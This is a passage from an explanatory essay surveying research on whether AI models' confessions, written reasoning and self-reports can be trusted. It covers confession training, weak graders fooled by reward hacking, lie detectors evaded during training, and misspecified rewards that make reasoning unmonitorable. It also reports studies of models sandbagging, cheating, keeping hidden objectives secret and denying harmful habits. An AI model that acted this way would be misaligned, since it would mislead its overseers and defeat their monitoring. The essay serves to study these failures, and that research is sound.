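Unlike hospitals and retailers, researchers who train AI models can test a credibility policy of their choosing by training two copies of the same model, one with the policy and one without. Any difference between the two copies' reports comes from the policy or from chance. The researchers also record what the model did on every task, so they can check which reports were right. The policy is usually a *reward*, a score that makes high-scoring outputs more common during training.

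### Confessions that cost nothing

A model that takes a shortcut may score better if its answer presents the shortcut as a proper solution. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a policy meant to remove this incentive from a separate report. The company's researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its leading models at the time, in three steps:

1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
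2. A further instruction asks for a *confession*, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts.
3. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

A model that cheats therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and earns more by admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line for turning oneself in. The scheme is more generous than the amnesty Ercole proposed for NHS witnesses, which would lift a penalty but not reward speaking up.

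During training, the grader had no list of which answers had really broken an instruction. The researchers did need to know this to evaluate the result, so they used tests designed to induce particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task or making up facts. Each test result had one of four outcomes:

| | Confession reports a lapse | Confession reports no lapse |
|---|---|---|
| The answer broke an instruction | True positive | False negative |
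| The answer followed its instructions | False positive | True negative |

Averaged across the tests, 4.4% of results were false negatives, in which the model broke an instruction and did not confess.

That is a share of all answers, not of lapses. It equals the lapse rate multiplied by the share of lapses that go unconfessed, so the same 4.4% can describe very different channels. Suppose three models each give 1,000 answers:

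| Lapses | Confessed | Not confessed | Share of lapses not confessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 396 | 44 | 10% |
| 88 | 44 | 44 | 50% |
| 44 | 0 | 44 | 100% |

The model in the bottom row never confesses. OpenAI's model is unlikely to resemble it, because OpenAI's tests induced misbehaviour and so lapses were probably common. But the 4.4% would also fall if a later model broke fewer instructions, so the share of known lapses that a model admits is still the better measure of candour.

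Averaging across tests can also hide a failure. If the rate of undisclosed lapses were 0.5% in each of nine tests and 39.5% in a tenth, the average would be only 4.4%.

Barak and colleagues break down the results of a newer training run by test. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made its confessions more likely to state that it had failed an objective and less likely to express uncertainty. Training changed little when the model had not misbehaved, because most of those confessions were already correct. But confessions appeared to get worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, in which the model is told that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%.

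After reading the sandbagging cases, the researchers attributed most of the decline to borderline confessions, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit doing so to stay under the limit. They treat this as a classification problem, but it could be a real loss for an auditor, who needs to know the reason for a wrong answer to tell sandbagging from an honest mistake.

### A judge that training can fool

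OpenAI also tested a grader that was easy to fool. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and a weaker model, which was bad at counting, graded both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the weak grader gave the answers higher scores, while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. Yet the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

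Suppose that early in training, the weak judge accepts 60 of 100 answers and the stronger evaluator finds that 50 are correct. Later, the judge accepts 80 of 100 and the evaluator finds that 30 are correct. The weak judge therefore accepted at least 10 wrong answers early on and at least 50 later. Anyone who looked only at its scores would conclude that training was working.

A check that sets the rewards is therefore a poor test of whether those rewards have done damage, because training favours whatever passes it. An auditor needs a more accurate verifier that was not used to set the rewards. This verifier can require a lot of work per answer, since a gap as large as the one in this example would show up in a random sample of 100 answers. Here a few lines of code would be enough, because they can count words.

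Why did the confessions improve under a judge that was just as easy to fool? Barak and colleagues argue that admitting a failure is often easier than hiding it. Take a task that the model has a 10% chance of solving properly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating. Cheating earns more on average. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time, but a true one can point to the evidence, so the judge might accept it 90% of the time. Honesty pays if

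v > h

where v is the probability that the judge accepts a true confession and h is the probability that it accepts a false one.

This argument is strongest for blatant cheating. If a lapse is hard to demonstrate, v falls, and if it is hard to detect, h rises. A subtle lapse can be both, and an auditor most needs a confession for lapses of that kind.

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from the model failing to register a mistake. Better incentives would not recover these. The confessions did improve, but this doesn't prove that rewarding them was the cause, because a model that practises a trick may become better at describing it anyway. Training another copy that learns the same trick but is not rewarded for confessing would test this.

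### Training models to admit mistakes

Training a model to be candid about small mistakes can make it candid about larger secrets. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each one, the model answered a school-level question and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks, such as organising travel for a conference. In half the runs, it also had a hidden objective, such as booking only one airline's flights even though they cost far more, and was told to keep it secret. When the researchers asked afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective. The trained version nearly always did, and it falsely reported one in at most 1% of the runs that had none.

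Li and colleagues summarise this with an *F1 score*, which combines sensitivity with the share of yes answers that are correct. The score rose from 0 to 0.98, which implies a sensitivity of about 96% or 97%. However, it depends on how common hidden objectives are. If only 10 of 1,000 agents had one, a false-alarm rate of 1% would make about half of all admissions wrong.

In some runs the model failed to carry out the hidden objective but still admitted to having one, so its admissions reflected what the researchers had told it to do rather than what it had done. With further questions, the researchers recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. Asking directly about a hidden objective worked better than asking whether the model's behaviour had been harmful. The model could also still see the objective in its instructions during the questioning. A goal picked up in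 training might be much harder for a model to report.

To call a false answer a lie, researchers have to show that the model had the right answer available. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and they look for evidence of that belief. In one of their five test settings, they kept only questions that a Claude model answered correctly when the wording was neutral and incorrectly when the user seemed to intend harm. Because the model could answer these questions correctly, its false answers are unlikely to come from ignorance, which is the second of the two rival explanations that any test of a reporting channel has to exclude.

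Before training, the models answered honestly 27% of the time across the five settings. The best training method raised this to 52%, and combining it with a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The training examples were honest replies to users who encouraged deception, on topics unrelated to the tests. These examples put pressure on the model to lie, whereas it would learn little about honesty from practicing questions it already answers truthfully.

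Lie detection improved less. When Wang and colleagues asked a model to judge its own statements, it rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest statement 82% of the time (chance would be 50%). Using a model with honesty training as the judge raised this to 88%.

One of their settings shows why admissions need a comparison group. The researchers trained a model to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the model said its solution was wrong for 77% of its wrong solutions, but also for 40% of its correct ones. If half its solutions were wrong, only 66% of its admissions would be true.

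### Has anyone built a channel reserved for honesty?

OpenAI hopes to train a model that tells the truth in its confessions even when its main answers mislead people. Nobody has clearly achieved this. Wang and colleagues tried to give models a separate honest personality, but this worked less well than training them to be honest and asking them to be.

OpenAI's confession results don't clearly show that a reporting channel would survive real pressure to conceal something, because the tests gave the model reasons to misbehave but not necessarily reasons to lie about it afterwards. After training, the model mainly improved by confessing to real lapses with less uncertainty. It may have become more honest, or it may just have checked its work more thoroughly, which is still useful but doesn't show that it would confess when it had a reason to lie.

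A more convincing experiment would start with a model that gives dishonest confessions, train the confessions, and check whether they become honest while the main answers remain misleading. Researchers could also ask the same question in an ordinary follow-up message. If the model told the truth there as often as in its confessions, the special channel would add nothing.

### Checking only what a detector flags

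Developers can't check every answer, so they may check only the suspicious ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested how training under this policy affects a model. A lie detector used the model's internal activity to flag suspected lies. A careful grader judged the flagged answers, and a cheap grader that preferred lies judged the rest.

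The researchers simulated both graders by assigning a truthful answer a score of 1, an unflagged lie 2 and a flagged lie −1. When a lie competed against a truthful answer, it won with probability

P(lie wins) = e^L / (e^L + e^T)

where L is the score of the lie and T is the score of the truthful answer. An unflagged lie therefore won 73% of the time and a flagged one 12%. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, lies would win only about 13% of comparisons, so the training data strongly favoured honesty.

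Even so, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest model after training and 14% from the largest, which had about 400 times as many parameters. The lower rate in the largest model is encouraging, but if the detector still caught 99% of lies, neither rate could have exceeded 1%. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that training produces. Retraining the detector on the new model's internal activity did not meaningfully change the rate of undetected lies. Another AI model judged which answers were deceptive, so its mistakes may account for part of these rates.

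The policy also worked badly when the detector was trained on a different kind of data. The detector then flagged so many truthful answers that Hollinsworth and colleagues call the false-alarm rate impractical.

### How researchers score written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is another reporting channel, although no one has asked the model to report anything. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, score it by giving the reasoning to a second model, the monitor, which has to say whether the first model did some particular thing. The score is

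monitorability = sensitivity × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A perfect monitor scores 1. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Unlike the F1 score or the number of bits, this score does not change merely because the behaviour becomes rarer.

Reasoning that scores below 0.25 can still be informative, because a channel that rarely raises the alarm gets a low score even if it is usually right when it does. In the earlier example of a thousand people, the score would fall from 0.76 before the policy to 0.20 after it, but a yes would still be right 69% of the time.

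Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- *Intervention* tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer.
- *Process* tests use problems with only a few known routes to the solution, and ask whether the monitor can find one of them in the reasoning.
- *Outcome* tests use behaviour that researchers can establish independently. If a model passes the tests for an impossible coding task, for example, it must have cheated.

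Intervention tests need a correction because a model may choose the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose it chooses that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then explains at least 60 of every 85 matching answers, or about 71%. A monitor that attributes at least that share to the hint gets the maximum sensitivity score.

Random variation can still make a reporting channel look degraded when it isn't. Late in one of OpenAI's large training runs, the model's reasoning seemed to reveal less and less about sandbagging. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the model had almost stopped sandbagging, so the apparent loss of candour reflected better behaviour, just as a fall in reports can reflect better health. Some questions still appeared to show it by chance, and on those the monitor had no real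 sandbagging to find. The researchers now use some of the model's answers to decide which questions qualify and the rest to calculate the score. With this correction, too few questions qualified late in the run to report a score.

Written reasoning and confessions reveal different things. Barak and colleagues found that a monitor often did worse with a confession than with the reasoning, although confessions helped in some tests. They point out that a confession covers only what somebody thought to ask about. But OpenAI reports that confessions still worked when the model had written no reasoning.

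In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint. The questions helped the monitor more when it could read the model's reasoning about them than when it saw only the replies. A model's direct answer about its own conduct may therefore leave out information that its reasoning contains.

### Rewards that make reasoning less informative

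Guan and colleagues caused damage on purpose to check that their evaluations could detect it. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its actions hard to predict, and its average score fell sharply. Its reasoning also became much shorter, but the score kept falling after the length had levelled off. They trained another model not to mention three topics. Only one of the 13 evaluations detected this, and the decline there was small.

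An average can easily miss such a narrow loss. If one score in 13 falls by 0.2 and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.015. For the same reason, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* offers only limited reassurance. OpenAI had accidentally graded the reasoning of some of its released models, much as Anthropic had exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to grading, and the paper found no clear reduction in the OpenAI models' monitorability. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot rule out effects that are harder to measure.

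Reasoning can also be uninformative when nobody has rewarded or punished it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models that began as identical copies. One of each pair received a reward that matched its instructions. The other received a *misspecified* reward, which favoured something the instructions did not ask for. There were three tasks:

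| Task | Instruction | What the misspecified reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Going over the limit |
| Comparing two answers | Judge them fairly | Preferring one company's model |
| Programming | Write correct code | Code that passed some tests but not all |

The rewards depended only on the final outputs. Both models in a pair saw the same prompts, so the monitor could not succeed just by spotting a hint that one of them had received.

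By the end of training, 87% of outputs from the models with misspecified rewards counted as cheating, compared with 5% from the control models. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating. The average monitorability score was 0.13, and a stronger monitor improved on a weaker one by only 0.09. In many cases the reasoning contained no sign that the output would depart from the instructions, so a stronger monitor had little more to detect.

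This matters for anyone trying to trace a loss of information to a credibility policy, because these researchers had no policy towards the reasoning. An auditor who looked only for penalties on candid reasoning would have found none. But the experiment is better evidence of low monitorability than of a decline in it. The models seldom cheated before training, so their reasoning had little cheating to reveal and there is no good earlier score for comparison.

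Yan and Hewitt also tried a remedy that does not require knowing what is wrong with the reward. They gave another language model a selection of outputs with their scores and asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model to mention this description in its reasoning.

| | Misspecified reward alone | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that cheated | 87% | 79% |
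| Cheating that the monitor flagged | 18% | 85% |
| Monitorability score | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The score improved much less than detection because the monitor also raised more false alarms. Some came from how the researchers labelled the programming task, where they did not count code that failed every test as cheating. Others were real mistakes, in which the monitor flagged reasoning from control models that had learned the right behaviour. The remedy did not always raise the score, which fell from 0.23 to 0.17 for one model on the writing task. The models also still cheated in most outputs, so the benefit was better detection of the cheating.

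Ordinary training choices may also affect whether a model's reasoning matches what it does. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks. The reasoning matched the model's behavior in one run but not in the other, which included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With only two runs, the difference could be a coincidence, but the penalty is common enough to deserve a larger test.

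### From experiments to models in use

Many of these experiments used models much smaller than the ones people now rely on. The largest model that Yan and Hewitt trained had about 120 billion parameters, and the models that Guan and colleagues pressured were the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI used a leading model for its confession study, but gave it relatively little training.

A reassuring result can also fail to hold for newer models. In December 2025, OpenAI concluded from two large training runs that this kind of training was not meaningfully reducing monitorability. Its report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) adds that Google DeepMind has found its newest model harder to monitor and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns.

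Rewards may not be the main cause. GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, so its reasoning may contain less of the work. Outsiders can't easily investigate, because developers base these findings largely on private tests. Davies and Bearman propose five measures that developers should disclose, beginning with access to the raw reasoning for qualified outsiders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reported only some of the five.

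Induced misbehaviour may also be easier to confess than misbehaviour that arises without instructions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents cheated. In 404 of them (59%), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned the method's validity in its own writing. But in 291 of those, the agent presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. It openly questioned the method in only the other 113, or 17% of the 681 runs. An auditor would therefore find a description of what happened far more often than an admission that something was wrong.

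Confessions also concern a particular answer that the model has just given, and a model that is candid about one answer may not be candid about its habits. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in situations described in general terms and compared their replies with their actual behaviour. The correlation was only 0.04, and the models tended to understate harmful behaviour. Asking them which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22, which suggests that some of the failure was denial.

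Denial doesn't seem to explain most of it. The researchers also tried a version in which a model only had to say how many statements on a list were true of it, so its answer didn't reveal whether the sensitive statement was one of them. Similar deniability had led workers in the garment factory to report far more harassment, but it did not help here. Workers know whether a supervisor hit them, but the models may have had little accurate information about their own habits to disclose.

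## Comparing an AI system's reports with its measured internal states

A model that describes its internal states inaccurately may be withholding information, or it may not have that information. Doctors face the same uncertainty when a patient reports no symptoms, and they can't look inside her mind to resolve it. Researchers can come closer to resolving it with a language model, because they can measure or induce an internal state and then ask the model about it.

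As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A concept such as bread shifts these numbers in a fairly consistent way, and researchers call that shift a *direction*. They can estimate it by taking the activations for a request about bread and subtracting the average for requests about unrelated words. *Steering* means adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

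new activations = old activations + α × direction

A larger α means stronger steering. The researchers know which runs they steered, so they can calculate sensitivity and the false-alarm rate directly. They train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to infer a state from the activations.

### Asking about a planted concept

In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced a test in which researchers plant a concept in a model and ask whether it detects an "injected thought". Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, applied the test mainly to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with public weights. They told the model that they would plant a concept in half of the trials. With strong steering, it detected 38% of implants across 500 concepts and raised no false alarms. The detection rate varied by concept, from 0% for silk to 100% for garlic.

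Naming the concept is less informative than detecting it, because pushing the activations towards bread makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question. For detection, the model has to say whether anything unusual happened, but steering might just make it more likely to say yes. Macar and colleagues cite a test on another model in which steering pushed it towards yes about as much when the question was whether 1+1=3. The lack of false alarms doesn't rule this out, because the trials without implants involved no steering.

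Their better evidence comes from steering activations in opposite directions between pairs of easily detected concepts, from the first towards the second and from the second towards the first. If detection depended on a single direction that made a yes answer more likely, at most one of the two changes should be detected. Both were detected in 23% of the pairs.

The model detected fewer implants and raised more false alarms when the researchers asked only whether it noticed anything unusual, without mentioning implants. A general question about a model's state may therefore fail to reveal something that a specific one would.

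### Weakening the habit of denial

Many models learn in post-training to deny having thoughts or feelings. Macar and colleagues suspected that this habit was hiding correct detections. To weaken the habit, they removed Gemma's *refusal direction*, the difference between its activations for harmful and harmless requests. The table shows the results with moderate steering. The last two columns are calculated for a test in which half of the trials have an implant, so a perfect reporter would convey 1 bit.

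| Version of Gemma | Implants detected | False alarms | Yes answers overall | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42% | about 41% | under 0.001 bits |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% | 5% | 0.06 bits |
| After post-training, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 36% | 0.28 bits |

The version that answered yes most often gave almost no information about whether an implant was present, because it answered yes about equally often with and without one. Post-training made the answers more informative, even though the share of yes answers fell from 41% to 5%. An auditor who only counted yes answers would wrongly conclude that training had suppressed the model's reports.

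Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised correct detections by 53 percentage points and false alarms by 7. If the model had just become more likely to say yes, both should have risen by similar amounts. So post-training seems to have made Gemma able to report implants but also suppressed most of those reports. Four other models improved too, though some by much less, and removing a random direction of the same size generally did not help.

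If only one trial in 100 had an implant, though, 8% of the third version's yes answers would be right. Removing the refusal direction also makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests, so this method is better suited to research than to a product.

Macar and colleagues also tried to counteract denial with more training. In *preference training*, a model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favour one. The training used about 1,000 pairs in which the favoured answer affirmed inner states and the other denied them. Detection improved on four of five models, with false alarms still close to zero. It improved on all five when the favoured answers made the more cautious claim that something in the model plays the same role as a feeling.

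*Imitation training*, in which a model learns to copy the favoured answers without seeing the alternatives, did not have this effect, and on the same data it often led models to claim detections indiscriminately. Preference training towards an emotional style, expressing surprise and delight, also produced more claims of detection, but false alarms rose sharply. Training a model to talk about its inner states can therefore produce many more reports without making them depend on those states.

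The ability to detect implants emerged without training in introspection. In OLMo, a model whose developers published its intermediate versions, false alarms exceeded correct detections by 11.5 points after imitation training. After ordinary preference training, correct detections exceeded false alarms by 9.8 points. Preference data about mathematics or programming alone was enough to produce some of this ability. Macar and colleagues don't know why comparing answers, as preference training does, matters.

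Researchers have traced part of the mechanism Gemma uses to report whether a concept has been planted in its internal states. Some components push the model towards answering no by default, and a planted concept weakens that push through many small signals. This default develops in post-training but remains after the refusal direction is removed, so weakening the model's tendency to deny may still leave some correct detections unreported.

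### A pain-related state that models did not report

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) studied a state that affected models' behaviour but almost never appeared in their reports. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a "pain direction" by contrasting descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other feelings. Ferrara added this direction to three models, Llama 8B, Qwen 7B and Qwen 32B, while they answered neutral requests, then asked them whether anything had changed. The possible answers were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

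A steered model might infer its state from the odd things it has just written, as a reader could. Ferrara therefore asked the same question in a *text-only* condition, in which the model saw its altered answer but the steering was off. If the model can report the state itself, it should do so more often with the steering on.

The results for Qwen 32B show how far the report can differ from other evidence of the state:

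- A probe told pain from sadness at least 99.6% of the time, using activations from the point where the report begins.
- Given a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the steered model deleted the photographs in 80% of trials. It never did so without steering, and did so in 29% of trials when steered towards sadness.
- The model named pain in none of 1,440 steered trials.
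- After brief training on other tasks, it named the state correctly in every test.

The smaller models gave similar results. At best, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, but in 3 of the same 120 it did so from the text alone. The follow-up training also used identical text whether or not the model was steered, so the trained models could get the right answer only from their activations.

Tagliabue and colleagues had released a modification that trains models to stop denying feelings, but it didn't help here. With one wording of the question, it made Qwen 7B report "a pattern with no emotional character" in more than 90% of trials. The model gave that answer just as readily without steering, so the new answer was uninformative too.

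Ferrara also kept the steering on while the models answered. At about the strength used in the earlier work, they named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a much higher strength, Llama named pain in 38% of reports about itself, but it also found pain in 38% of neutral passages attributed to someone else, so steering had changed how it judged emotion in general, not just what it reported about itself.

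The name "pain direction" may be misleading. When Llama completed sentences beginning "I feel" under this steering, it used words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", and never a word for physical pain. If the steered state is closer to shame, that could explain why a model didn't choose pain from the list. It can't explain why, in 78% to 100% of reports made while the steering was on, the three unmodified models answered that nothing had changed.

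The behavioural effect also depends on the comparison. When the alternative was a switch connected to nothing, sadness and pain each led Qwen 32B to delete the photographs in 56% of trials. A successful probe shows that an outside classifier can read a state, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it answers.

Ferrara's training may have created a way to report the state rather than revealed an existing one. In another experiment, models learned to name six planted states and were then tested on five new ones. They named the new states correctly in at most 6% of trials under the wording used in training. Qwen 7B called sadness "pain" every time, which suggests that it had learned labels for particular patterns rather than a general way to report its internal states.

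The models and planted states were different from those in the Gemma experiments, so these findings don't contradict the Gemma results. But they mean that success at reporting planted states such as bread or garlic is weak evidence that a model could report a state relevant to its welfare.

### Self-descriptions that fit other models

Planted states last only a moment, but users and developers often want to know about a model's habits. *Strangers to Themselves* found almost no link between models' general self-descriptions and their behaviour. Even when 12 models saw the exact test questions and predicted their own behaviour, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.24. Their predictions of what capable AI agents in general would do matched their own behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

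The researchers then compared each model's predictions with the behaviour of every other model. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the others. If models had private knowledge of their habits, the first correlation should be much higher than the second. The average of the other models' answers also predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answer did (0.35 against 0.24), but this is weaker evidence because averaging several guesses reduces random error even when no model has special knowledge.

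Seeing their own past results did not give models an advantage either. When a model read part of its own record, its predictions for other situations correlated with its behaviour at 0.19. A separate model that read the same record reached 0.28.

The models understated their own harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points, compared with what they said about AI agents in general. A constant understatement need not destroy information, because a receiver who knows its size can add it back. But on a test of misuse under pressure, every model said it would never misbehave, so its answers could not show which situations were riskier. When asked about AI agents in general, the models gave answers that varied again and had a correlation of 0.26 with the models' own behaviour. They gave the same flat denial about any other model mentioned by name, so the denial mostly hid general knowledge about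 AI systems.

Attempts to get past the denial worked only for particular models and tests. Asking in slang and remarking that models do this all the time raised the correlation to 0.47 for one model on the misuse test, but the same wording produced flat denials or noise from the others. A method that gave models deniability helped one model on a different test. An auditor who had tried only one of these models could easily have concluded that a method worked in general when it didn't.

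Training a model on its own record improved some of its predictions, but it also changed the behaviour the model was learning to predict. After training, the model's descriptions of itself partly matched how it had behaved before.

### What steering a claim of experience shows

The hardest reports to check are claims of subjective experience. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt told seven models to focus on their own act of focusing, then asked what the direct experience was, if any. Six described an experience in 66% to 100% of trials, compared with at most 2% under three other prompts. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, described one in every trial even when asked without preparation.

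The researchers then steered *features*, which are recurring patterns in a model's activations that researchers can label by the text that triggers them. They picked features of Llama 3.3 70B related to deception and roleplay. The model nearly always said it was conscious when they suppressed these features, and did so much less often when they strengthened them.

The evidence doesn't establish that the model's usual denials of experience are a kind of deception. Researchers have no trials in which they know that experience was absent, so they can't calculate a false-alarm rate. Berg and colleagues don't treat the model's claims of experience as direct evidence of consciousness. *Who Put the I in AI?* instead favours the explanation that models draw on people's many written descriptions of experience, without representing this as pretence. If so, suppressing features for deception would not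 reveal a hidden truth.

*Who Put the I in AI?* also traces where denials come from. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) used to train an older family of models. It appears about 2,660 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues used for post-training a small OLMo model. When that model was asked a plain question, 23 of 25 answers denied that it was conscious, but when it was told to ignore its guidelines, 19 of 25 claimed that it was. A denial with this history is no better evidence than an affirmation.

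The paper objects to how researchers choose the direction for steering. In one experiment it discusses, they subtracted the activations for answers that denied consciousness from those for answers that affirmed it. Adding the result made models claim consciousness more often. But a direction built from reports may represent only the tendency to give those reports. If so, steering with it changes the reports without showing whether they respond to the internal state they describe.

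The paper therefore proposes that researchers identify the state by something other than its effect on reports, then change it while keeping the question the same and check whether the report changes to match. Experiments with planted concepts pass this test in a narrow way, because researchers find the direction for bread from text about bread and then ask the model whether it noticed anything. The pain study also identified its direction independently of reports, but the reports didn't change with the state. The features that Berg and colleagues steered are also independent of reports, but they concern deception and roleplay, so steering them can't show that a report of experience depends on experience.

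### Telling a suppressed channel from a missing one

A suppressed channel and a missing one can both produce constant denial, but they should respond differently when researchers weaken the denial or test new states:

| Test | If the channel is suppressed | If there is no usable channel |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken denial without teaching the model any correct answers | Correct reports rise much more than false alarms | Correct reports and false alarms rise together, or neither rises |
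| Train the model to report some states, then test it on others | It reports many of the new states correctly | It gives them old labels or says that nothing changed |

Gemma's answers fit the middle column. Macar and colleagues also trained a small addition to the model on 400 concepts, and the model's detection of 100 other concepts improved by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. The results for pain mostly fit the right-hand column, but they don't rule out suppression, because the modification that removed denial may have missed whatever was blocking the report.

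Ferrara proposes a more direct test. Researchers would record how steering changes the activations at the point where the report forms, then copy that change into a run without steering. They would do this both in an ordinary model and in one trained to name the state. If only the trained model named it, the copied activations would contain enough information for a correct report, and the ordinary model would be failing to use it. If neither did, the copy might have left out something necessary for a correct report. Ferrara has tried a simpler version, adding the pain direction at a single position, and the models still rarely named pain. But this version does not reproduce the full change that steering causes and did not include a trained model for comparison.

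Even clear suppression would not show that a policy had damaged a working channel. Before post-training, Gemma could not distinguish trials with an implant from those without one, so there was no accurate reporting for a policy to damage. To attribute damage to rewarding denial, researchers would need to start with a model that already reports implanted states accurately and train two copies, rewarding denial in only one. If that copy then detected fewer implants while false alarms stayed the same, the policy would have made its reports less informative.
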